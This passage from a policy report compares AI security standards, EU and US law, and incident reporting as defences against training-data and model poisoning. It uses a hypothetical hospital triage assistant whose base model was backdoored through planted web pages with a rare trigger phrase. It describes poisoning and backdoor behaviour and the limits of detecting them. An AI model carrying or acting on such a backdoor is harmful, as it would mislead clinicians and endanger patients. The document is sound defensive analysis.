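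| 5.2.1-4.2 | Proportionate protection of training data that could be confidential | Shall | Hardly, since "proportionate" has no definition |
| 5.2.2-1 | A review of access controls and suitable measures to secure data and training | Shall | Yes, with access to records |
| 5.2.2-2 | Controls on attacks through an online interface, such as rapid poisoning | Shall | Yes, by sending requests |
| 5.2.2-3 | Separate environments for any training data that is not public | Shall | Yes, with access to the systems |
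| 5.2.3-3 | Fresh evaluations of any released model before using it | Shall | Yes, with the test reports, but no test is specified |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Documentation that lists the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data | Should | Yes, if the developer shares it |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Hashes for model components passed to others | Shall | Yes, for anyone who receives a component |
| 5.2.4-2 | A record of how the developer obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Shall | Yes, with access to records |
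| 5.2.4-2.1 | The source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection in that record | Should | Yes, by sampling entries |
| 5.2.5-4 | Tests that outputs do not reveal non-public training data | Should | Yes, by trying to extract it |
| 5.3.1-1 | Notice to users of how their data will be used, for instance in retraining | Shall | That a notice exists, yes |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analysis of logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of poisoning | Should | Yes, with access to records |
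| 5.5.1-1 and -2 | Secure disposal of training data and models on transfer or retirement | Shall | Partly, since nobody can easily prove that no copy remains |

An outsider can check the hashes, the notice to users, the online interface and the model's outputs without much help from the developer. Most of the other checks depend on the developer's records. The standard doesn't require developers to show these records to customers, and only recommends that they share their documentation. According to the UK government, the drafters made this a recommendation because some developers might find sharing complicated.

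Provision 5.1.2-2 is the most demanding as written but the least useful, because nobody can demonstrate that a system withstands poisoning. The American TrojAI programme found that there is not yet a way to show that a large model has no backdoor. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is too easy to satisfy. A company could meet it with the kind of data filters that Draganov and colleagues tested, which missed nearly all of the poisoned answers.

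The provisions on records are better, because they describe something a company can do and an auditor can verify. The reason given in the standard is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". But the required record can be as general as "a crawl of the public web", which wouldn't let a developer tell whether its data included a site later reported as malicious. Listing the source and time of collection would make that possible, but the standard only recommends it. Requiring it would have added little work, since a crawler already has both when it copies a page.

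The standard also has a gap in its rules for curators. The joint guidance of 2025 recommends that curators publish hashes, which stop split-view poisoning if developers check them, but the standard requires hashes only from developers and only for model components.

If everyone in the triage case had followed every requirement, the base model's developer would still have trained on the planted pages. The supplier would have re-run its evaluations and seen normal results, because none of them contained the rare phrase. The hospital would have tested the assistant and installed it. The requirements would have helped later, after a nurse reported a strange delay. Developers and system operators must publish a policy for reporting weaknesses and maintain plans for incidents and recovery, so there would have been a process for handling the report. If the developer had also kept the recommended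 record of page addresses and dates, it could have checked whether the suspect pages were in its data.

### Why the requirements are vague

The British drafters deliberately removed deadlines and some details. The UK government said it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, and that changes in technology might make some provisions outdated. That is a fair reason to leave out particular detection methods, but a weaker reason to be vague about records, which don't go out of date in the same way.

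ETSI puts the detail in other documents. The implementation guide gives worked examples, and ETSI planned a further specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade body techUK, described this specification as still in development after the standard was published. Unless the specification turns phrases such as "checks and sanitisation" into pass-or-fail questions, two honest assessors could reach different verdicts on the same company.

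### ISO/IEC 27090

A joint ISO and IEC committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data and model poisoning, model theft, prompt injection, and attempts to work out which data a model trained on, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a web page by a company that runs a site on security standards. The standard spends about a page on each attack, describing how it works, its consequences, and ways to detect it and limit the damage. Annexes show where attacks occur in an AI system's life cycle and discuss federated learning.

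Unlike EN 304 223, which sets requirements, the standard only offers guidance on threats. A hospital could therefore use it to understand data poisoning, but could not usefully ask a supplier to prove conformity with it.

IsecT criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insider threats. Giving little attention to accidents is reasonable in a document about attacks, but neglecting insiders is a more serious gap because they have the best access to fine-tuning data.

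The ISO standard also costs money to read, while ETSI's is free to download. DIN's catalogue entry for the final draft, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), lists prices from €233.60. That is little for a bank but would discourage a volunteer who maintains a public dataset.

### Speed and breadth of agreement

| Text | Started | Finished | Who had to agree | Content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | Consultation opened May 2024 | January 2025 | UK government | Voluntary requirements | Free |
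| ETSI TS 104 223 | Early 2025, from the Code | April 2025 | An ETSI committee | Voluntary requirements | Free |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Vote opened September 2025 | December 2025 | Standards bodies of over 30 European countries | Voluntary requirements | Free |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022 | October 2026 | Standards bodies worldwide | Guidance | From €233.60 for the final draft |

The British text went from a consultation draft to a European Standard in under 19 months, less than half the time ISO needed. According to IsecT's blog post *AI security standard 27090* (2026), an ISO standard usually takes three years or more because of the effort of getting everyone involved to agree.

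The dates only partly support this. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) lists a draft from April 2025 that was open for comment until 9 July. The committee therefore took about three years to produce a public draft and another eighteen months to publish the standard. ETSI avoided most of that early work because the British government gave it a finished text, based on guidelines that agencies from 18 countries had signed. ETSI's route took 25 months, counting from those guidelines.

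Brazilian companies may join ETSI and download its standard, but Brazil's national standards body had no vote on it. That body can vote on ISO standards if it takes part in the committee, and a regulator outside Europe may find it easier to rely on a text that its own country helped to approve. ISO's wider vote did not produce requirements in this case. That may be a coincidence, since the committee set out to write guidance, but countries with different laws and industries find it easier to agree on a description of poisoning than on what a company must do about it.

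ETSI's speed also led to mistakes. The specification took under three months, and the faults in the text suggest that few people checked it line by line, either then or during the vote.

### NIST, OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes drafts, invites comments from anyone, and decides on the final wording itself, without a vote of national bodies. Its catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, supplies names and definitions that others can build on. NIST issued the current edition in 2025 to replace one from 2023.

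Two newer NIST projects are closer to instructions. The first is a set of control overlays, which NIST proposed in a concept paper in August 2025. Each overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular use of AI, such as chatbots, AI agents or model development. American federal agencies already use the catalogue, so they could apply an overlay within their existing security process. The second project is a cybersecurity profile for AI, which adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI, so data poisoning is only one part of its subject. By May 2026 ETSI had mapped its standard to the profile and to Singapore's guidelines, which should help companies that sell in several markets.

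Industry groups also write their own guidance. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that relies largely on volunteers, is best known for its lists of the ten most serious security risks in a type of software. Its 2023 list for applications built on language models ranked training data poisoning third. The 2025 list ranks poisoning fourth and widens it to cover tampering with models and with data that a system retrieves. A developer can read the list in an afternoon, but it sets no requirements to conform to. OWASP is also directly linked to the ETSI text, because one of its co-chairs, John Sotiropoulos, led the writing of the British implementation guide.

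Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies founded the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024 to share advice and tools. Its members know how large models are built, but they also sell them, so buyers have reason to be as cautious about its advice as about any rules that companies write for themselves.

### Too many documents

A small firm that wants to protect its training data could start with any of these texts. EN 304 223 refers readers to 12 other documents under Principle 2 alone. Some respondents to the British consultation were already confused by the number of cybersecurity codes the government had issued.

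In April 2026 OWASP, NIST, the Coalition for Secure AI, the training company SANS Institute and several others formed MOSAIC to coordinate their work and reduce fragmentation in AI security standards. In the group's announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), Rob T. Lee of SANS complains that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI Exchange, says MOSAIC will connect existing frameworks rather than write another. The members plan to agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and OWASP has contributed a shared vocabulary that links related terms and controls across documents.

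The announcement overstates the harm by claiming that fragmentation causes real incidents. It cites a SANS survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. A lack of skills is a different problem from conflicting advice, and the survey does not show that one caused the other. The announcement also doesn't name ETSI or ISO among the founders, although members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, attended the forum. A vocabulary that left out the two formal standards would be of limited use to a hospital writing a contract.

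Some overlap is harmless. Several documents recommend hashes and access controls, and a supplier that adopts them for one buyer will satisfy others. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem. A supplier could truthfully tell the hospital that it has assessed data poisoning as EN 304 223 defines it without ever having looked at the retrieved documents, which OWASP's list includes.

### Small firms and poorer countries

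The British consultation is one of the few parts of this process with published figures on who took part. Of the 72 organisations that stated where they were based, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe, which leaves one organisation for everywhere else. The UK government mentions responses from Oceania but none from Africa or Latin America. Trade associations also replied on behalf of members in other countries, and ETSI reports that the Code and the 2023 guidelines together drew comments from over 20 countries and every inhabited continent. Still, a text that will be promoted worldwide had very little input from the places where buyers have the least power to question a supplier.

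ETSI's defenders can point out that a country can adopt a standard without having helped write it. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) notes that Australia, several of whose government bodies belong to ETSI, based its rules for smart devices on an earlier ETSI standard. But Australia could afford to send experts to ETSI, and many countries can't.

For small firms, the main obstacle is the work involved. The standard applies to companies of any size, and to individual developers. A firm like the triage supplier would need a staff training programme, an asset inventory, a threat analysis, an audit trail, plans for incidents and recovery, and tests of the models it downloads. In the consultation, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs expected financial or other effects, but very few gave figures. The UK government replied that the impact of a successful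 attack outweighs the cost of good security. That reply leaves out how likely an attack is, which matters a great deal to a firm with a few thousand labelled cases and no known enemies.

The free text and the implementation guide, which the government intended particularly for small and medium-sized firms, make the standard easier to understand but not cheaper to follow. Lighter requirements for small suppliers would be cheaper to follow but would put patients at greater risk. A hospital could instead pay the supplier a little more to meet the few provisions that matter most against poisoning, such as hashes, records of data sources and a way to report problems.

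### Keeping up with new attacks

The wording of EN 304 223 was largely settled in January 2025, before Souly and colleagues published the 250-document study and Draganov and colleagues published the teacher-model attack that data filters missed. The standard also recommends the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks as further reading, though NIST had replaced it months before the vote. In its blog post, IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 on similar grounds, asking why a text begun in 2022 stayed so narrow when some later developments were predictable.

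New attacks make some provisions less useful than others. Given the results on filters, the requirement to check and clean data is less useful, because a company can now carry out the checks properly and learn almost nothing. The same results strengthen the case for keeping records of data sources, which help however the poison works, and do not affect the provision on hashes.

Standards bodies can also revise their work. IsecT expects later editions of ISO/IEC 27090 to keep the good parts and drop the worst, and techUK reports that the British government will update its Code to match the European Standard. Revision is easiest for NIST and OWASP, which need no international vote. A workable division would leave lasting duties, such as keeping records, to the formal standards and let NIST and OWASP maintain the lists of attacks and tests. EN 304 223 already partly does this by treating NIST's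 catalogue as background, although citing the latest edition instead of a fixed one would work better.

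## How law, public purchasing and audits make standards binding

The guidelines and standards described so far are voluntary for suppliers. They become binding if a law refers to them, if a customer writes them into a contract, or if an auditor must check a product against them before it can be sold. These methods are often combined, since a law can require an audit and the auditor then needs a standard.

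Laws, contracts and audits also differ in how far they reach up the supply chain. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and an auditor can inspect only what the audited company can show. A law can bind any company that sells in a country's market, but it cannot easily bind a volunteer abroad who publishes a free dataset. The poison in the triage assistant came from web pages that the hospital's supplier had never seen, so it matters whether a rule covers training data or only the finished system.

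### What the AI Act requires on poisoning

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its strictest conditions on high-risk systems, which include software that triages emergency patients.

Article 15(5) of the Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* web page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under their own name, which here is the small supplier. A downloaded base model is a pre-trained component, so the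 supplier is responsible for a backdoor that someone else planted in it, even though the supplier has never seen the model's training data.

The paragraph has gaps. It concerns "unauthorised third parties", a poor description of a bribed labeller, whom the supplier authorised to label the data. Like ETSI's standard, it limits data poisoning to training data, which leaves out the hospital's guidelines. Article 15 also requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its resistance to attack. A backdoor barely affects accuracy, so the hospital could receive a correct and reassuring figure for a poisoned product. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the article and look to standards, benchmarks and measurement methods to bring the legal terms closer to what machine-learning researchers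 can test.

Article 10 regulates the data more directly, requiring providers to train high-risk systems on datasets that meet quality criteria. These include attention to where the data came from and, as far as possible, freedom from errors. A wrong label breaches this requirement whether the labeller made it by mistake or on purpose. The article plainly applies to the supplier's past cases. It is much less clear whether it applies to the trillions of tokens used to train a base model that the supplier downloaded, and if it does, no small firm could comply.

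### How a harmonised standard gives legal cover

A provider reading Article 15 has to decide which measures are "appropriate". Harmonised standards are meant to settle this. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether a finished standard reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That citation creates a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who doubts a product that follows the standard has to show where it falls short of the law. Using the standard is optional, but a provider that doesn't has to make the whole case for compliance itself, which few small firms would choose to do.

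The presumption covers only the articles that the standard addresses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the Act in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures. The Commission cited it in October, and the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption for Article 17 only. The triage supplier could therefore follow the standard fully without gaining any presumption on poisoning.

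The cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) is unfinished. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, went to national bodies for comment in May 2026, and German comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, the draft's catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The quality standard took about three months to go from publication to citation. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in April 2027, eight months before the first high-risk duties begin. That schedule may slip, since the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026.

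To speed up delayed standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote if national comments were favourable. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and defers any comments to the next version. Known errors could therefore remain in a standard used to judge legal compliance. The ETSI standard kept some of its mistakes even after a vote.

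The draft closely follows the Act's wording, with separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and the same five for model poisoning. Its clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria would help an auditor more than the general duty to evaluate in ETSI's text. Its definition of poisoning includes data that a system retrieves, although its scope repeats the Act's narrower phrase. The introduction states that techniques are less mature for some kinds of system than others, and allows providers to use other measures if they justify them in their documentation. This is a fair response to the failures of the TrojAI detectors on large models, but it means that auditors will sometimes have to judge a provider's written justification.

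High-risk systems now also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they satisfy certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. The maker must still show in its declaration of conformity that the product has the protection Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reported progress on that law in November 2026. This route spares companies a second set of paperwork, but it may not help the triage supplier because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

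### The move to 2027 and 2028

Duties for high-risk AI were to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the cybersecurity standard is still missing.

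The triage assistant could fall under either date, because it is a listed use and may also be a medical device. The amended article doesn't state which date applies to products in both groups, so a cautious supplier would prepare for the earlier one. The requirements for medical devices may change again. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 15.

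A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the hospital buys the assistant in early 2027, the supplier may never have to provide the protection Article 15 requires. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include a public hospital, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption spares suppliers from having to rebuild old products quickly, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would replace a suspect base model.

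### The largest general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of the content used for training, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. This requirement only makes providers describe their training data, so a truthful summary could list a poisoned dataset that nobody had checked.

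Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the 520-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens would be well above the line:

6 × (5.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵

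A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. Small firms tend to adapt models of this size or smaller, so the base model inside the triage assistant would probably not be subject to the security duty unless the Commission designated it individually. The people who drafted the details assumed that the duty would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

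The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers security in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the aim of this part as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft. A developer could meet that aim and still train on planted web pages, because planting them requires no break-in. The law firm BCLP notes that the code gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. This could in principle remove poisoned data, but the code does not require it, and following the code does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

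### What an auditor can see

Conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act before it goes on sale. For most listed uses, the provider does this check itself. If medical-device law requires an outside body to approve the triage assistant, that body must examine the AI requirements at the same time. It is called a notified body because a national authority has approved it and notified the EU.

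A notified body can demand access to the training, validation and testing data and, if other checks are not enough, to the model itself. It could sample the supplier's labelled cases, look for a clinician whose labels differ oddly from the rest, and ask for the records behind them. It could not check the base model's training data this way without the developer's cooperation, because the supplier doesn't have that data. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. They will be learning to audit machine learning as the first applications arrive.

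Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk AI product only if such standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the high-risk requirements. Those requirements include cybersecurity, so the option is unavailable without a cybersecurity standard or a substitute.

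### Who owes what when the hospital buys

The hospital is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and make sure that input data under their control is relevant. The hospital's guidelines arguably count as input data, so the duty to keep that data relevant is the closest the hospital has to a duty to guard them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the backdoor's trigger appears once a year in each hospital, a hospital that keeps its logs for only six months has about an even chance of still having a record of the latest case.

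| Party | Main EU duty relevant to poisoning | When it applies | Does it reach training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Data quality (Article 10) and resilience to poisoning (Article 15) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes for its own cases; for the base model, mostly through the finished result |
| Base model's developer | Summary of training content | August 2025 for new models | Disclosure only |
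| Base model's developer | Written agreement with the supplier | With the high-risk duties | Only if the agreement covers it |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model | Cybersecurity of the model and its infrastructure | August 2025 | Not planted web pages |
| Hospital | Monitoring, logs and relevant input data | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| Dataset curator | None of these | – | – |

The written agreement could help the supplier most. Under Article 25(4), a company that provides a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give. Publishers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. The developer of a free base model would therefore have to reach an agreement with the small firm that downloaded it, and under the Omnibus, breaching this duty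 can bring a fine. A developer probably could not negotiate with thousands of downloaders, so a standard form promising little is more likely. Even a short form could commit the developer to publish hashes and answer questions about a suspect source.

These requirements don't cover the curator of a poisoned public dataset, who neither sells an AI system nor supplies a model. Article 25(4) doesn't name datasets, and even if a regulator treated one as a component, the exemption for freely licensed components would probably apply to the curator. The supplier remains liable for the result, but the curator, who could have checked the data most easily, has no duty to do so.

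The hospital can narrow the gap before 2027 through its contract. Besides selected provisions of ETSI's standard, the contract could require the supplier to use only datasets with published hashes and to replace the base model if evidence of poisoning appears. The hash requirement would put pressure on dataset curators but would not bind them. One district hospital has little bargaining power, and the supplier may not be able to obtain what it promises. Hospitals that bought together could ask for more, and their suppliers would then have a reason to choose developers who answer questions.

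### American purchasing rules and promises

The US government is using defence purchasing to set security requirements for AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its purchasing rules. The framework must address risks including data poisoning in the supply chain, so Congress evidently meant it to cover training data as well as finished systems. Contractors have no new obligations until the department writes the terms into contracts.

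The US Department of Defense required contractors to follow a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information, but relied on their promises to do so. In 2019 its inspector general found that they did not follow the standard consistently. The department has since introduced a certification scheme that requires some contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win work.

California relies on requiring developers to publish information. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators and protect unreleased model weights. As signed, the act did not require an audit or set rules for screening training data. A separate state law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used. If a dataset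 is later found to be poisoned, this summary would help a supplier find out whether a model was trained on it.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms cover how a company supervises itself, not any particular dataset, though an auditor with a broad enough mandate could ask how the company screens its data. A hospital will learn little from the auditors' findings unless they become public.

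### Compel now or wait?

The strongest evidence that standards need to be binding is that people adopt even easy precautions unevenly, such as the hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended to dataset maintainers. The defence contractors fell short even though they had signed contracts. Suppliers that pay for careful records also compete with suppliers that don't, and buyers can't easily tell their products apart. A legal minimum removes the advantage a supplier gets from spending less on records.

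One argument for waiting is that tests can neither show that a large model is free of backdoors nor reliably detect poisoned data. If a law required data filters, companies would pay for a check that does little against attacks like the teacher-model attack, and they might trust the result. The EU set deadlines before the standards existed and then had to postpone those deadlines, which also weakens the case for early legal requirements.

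The cost of compliance is a valid objection, but the law can lower that cost without removing the duty. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. It also makes quality procedures proportionate to a firm's size, while keeping the same level of protection.

Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to prevent. A provider can write a good justification for weak measures, and an auditor with no reliable test of the model will tend to grade the document instead. The committee writing the standard also has more influence than its members' votes suggest, because the regulator starts from the committee's view of what evidence is sufficient. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has examined a complaint about the transparency of the standard-writing process and the mix of experts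 on the committee.

These objections don't apply equally to every duty. Hashes, dated records of sources and written agreements with model developers cost little compared with retraining a model, and auditors can already check them by sampling. Governments have little reason to delay requiring them from companies that sell high-risk systems. They should not make detection tests compulsory until someone shows that the tests work on models of the size being sold. Until then, requiring companies to disclose which tests they ran and what the tests missed would be more useful than setting a pass mark.

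## Reporting attacks and testing models together

A company can use a record of its data sources to trace a bad file. Other companies that used the same file still need to be warned, and it is rarely clear who is responsible for warning them.

### One supplier's report

Suppose nurses have complained to the triage supplier about two patients who waited too long, and an engineer there notices the same rare phrase in both sets of notes. She runs each set through the assistant 20 times with the phrase and 20 times without it. The assistant rates the patients as minor cases almost every time when the phrase is included, but as urgent when it is removed. She can't see the base model's training data, but its developer has published a list of the public datasets it used. One of them, a collection of health pages copied from the web, has several hundred documents that pair the phrase with advice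 not to worry.

She has good reason to be suspicious but doesn't know who wrote the pages or how many other models learned from them. She should call the hospitals first, because they can protect patients the same day by ignoring the assistant's ratings. Everyone else she might tell can do only part of the remaining work.

| Whom she tells | What they need from her | What they can do | What they can't do |
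|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using the assistant | A plain warning, the phrase and the affected versions | Stop using it and recheck past patients | See whether other products are affected |
| Base model's developer | The model's hash and the results of her tests | Search the training data, warn customers, retrain | Reach people who downloaded the model anonymously |
| Dataset's curator | The suspect documents and their hashes | Remove them from the next release and post a notice | Delete copies that others already hold |
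| Hosting platform | The same list, and the account that uploaded the files | Label or remove the files | Recall earlier downloads |
| National cybersecurity agency | The web domains, dates and test results | Compare them with other reports and warn whole sectors | Usually, order a curator to act |
| Medical-device regulator | A formal report if a patient came to harm | Demand a correction or recall of the assistant | Withdraw a free dataset |

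Only the curator and the platform can withdraw the data, and neither has a full list of its users, so a warning to all of them has to be public. But if the warning includes the phrase, anyone who reads it learns how to set off the backdoor. The risk would be small for a triage assistant, since strangers seldom write in patients' notes, but large for a bank's fraud filter, where criminals choose much of the input. Leaving out the phrase would protect the bank but make it harder for other suppliers to test their own models.

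The engineer has already isolated the phrase, so she can send it without any patient's details. A hospital with one unexplained delay doesn't know which words caused it. It would have to send either the full notes, which privacy law may forbid, or a report that nobody can match with others.

Guidance on the form of such a report is starting to appear. The first sample playbook in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) covers detecting poisoned training data. The framework also describes how to divide duties in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. This would help a bank or a large developer, but the triage firm has no such team, and the people it needs to reach work at other organisations.

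### Why software catalogues fit badly

Security researchers have a well-tested routine for reporting flaws in ordinary software. They tell the maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published flaw a unique number, and a separate scoring system rates its severity from 0 to 10. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into very many products. The CVE entry listed the faulty versions, the flaw scored 10, and the volunteers who maintained Log4j released a corrected version within days. That fix was incomplete and they had to release more, but at each stage users knew which version to install.

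A poisoned model has no faulty line of code to correct. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which followed a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022 for companies, academics, lawyers and officials. Weaknesses in AI are hard to predict before training because they usually come from how the training data and method interact. Since repairs are costly and sometimes impossible, Musser and colleagues expected companies to keep using systems with known weaknesses and limit the damage by other means.

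Version numbers also help less. Suppose 20 base models were trained on the health pages and other developers adapted each one 50 times. The 1,000 resulting models would all have different hashes, and the backdoor may have faded in some and survived in others. An entry naming the 20 base models would miss the products that hospitals use, unless every supplier had recorded which base model it started from.

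A flaw's severity also depends on how the model is used. A backdoor that is a nuisance in a game could be fatal in an emergency department. People may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of wearing sunglasses to make facial recognition harder, which could count as an attack or as normal behaviour. Log4j had maintainers, but responsibility for a poisoned model is split among the data curator, the developer and the supplier.

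Even so, most people at the workshop thought the existing procedures were broad enough for many AI weaknesses and saw no need for separate ones. For poisoning, this seems right about datasets but too optimistic about models. A dataset release has a publisher, a date and a hash, so a catalogue could list a poisoned release much as it would a faulty version of Log4j. But the listing would not establish whether a particular model was dangerous, because a model trained on the listed file might be safe and one trained on a cleaned copy might not be.

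The workshop's participants also complained in 2022 that there was no trusted forum for exchanging reports in confidence. Most of what they knew about attacks came from academics, security firms and companies' own testers. Several forums, described below, have opened since then, but disclosure procedures have changed less. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, the 2026 article on the OECD's website, still says that existing procedures are poorly suited to AI weaknesses.

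NIST is revising its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover attacks on AI systems and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. Related guidance would deal with incidents involving training data, models and the AI supply chain. The plans follow a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, who asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They noted that an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the conditions of an incident, so the engineer's 40 runs per patient would be more useful to an investigator than a single screenshot, if she also recorded the model's version and settings.

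Separating attacks from malfunctions makes sense for writing guidance but is awkward for the person filing the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), slides from the same workshop, notes that it is difficult to infer causes from a system's visible behaviour. The engineer would not know at first whether she had found sabotage or an accident in the data, so a good form would let her describe what happened and leave the cause blank.

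### Where a report can go now

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. This voluntary guide has checklists of what companies should send the agency about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and it explains how CISA would check and share the information. CISA developed it through exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed an AI incident. An engineer can use the playbook to find out where to send a report and what to include, but it gives CISA no power over a dataset's curator. Public figures on how often companies have used it are hard to find, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

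CISA's role has also become less certain. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that proposed adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. By November, the White House had set up an AI task force without CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

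The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks, hospitals and other sectors already use such centres to share warnings about attacks. The AI centre doesn't appear to have opened. If it opens, its membership rules will be important for defending against poisoning, because a centre for large developers alone would leave out the curators and small suppliers.

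The government has moved faster on ordinary software. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI tools find. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), engineers from industry and government will check, rank and fix the reported flaws, including those in open-source software that volunteers maintain. Gold Eagle doesn't cover poisoned datasets, which also have unpaid maintainers and would benefit from a team that could verify reports and help with the cleaning.

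MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI, including poisoning training data. ATLAS also collects cases. In one, someone uploaded many altered copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. Some of the copies didn't even run, but security tools still classified them as the ransomware. The case comes close to real-world poisoning, though it isn't clear that it weakened anyone's protection. ATLAS is useful for deciding what to test, but it describes methods, so a supplier can't use it to check whether a particular dataset is safe.

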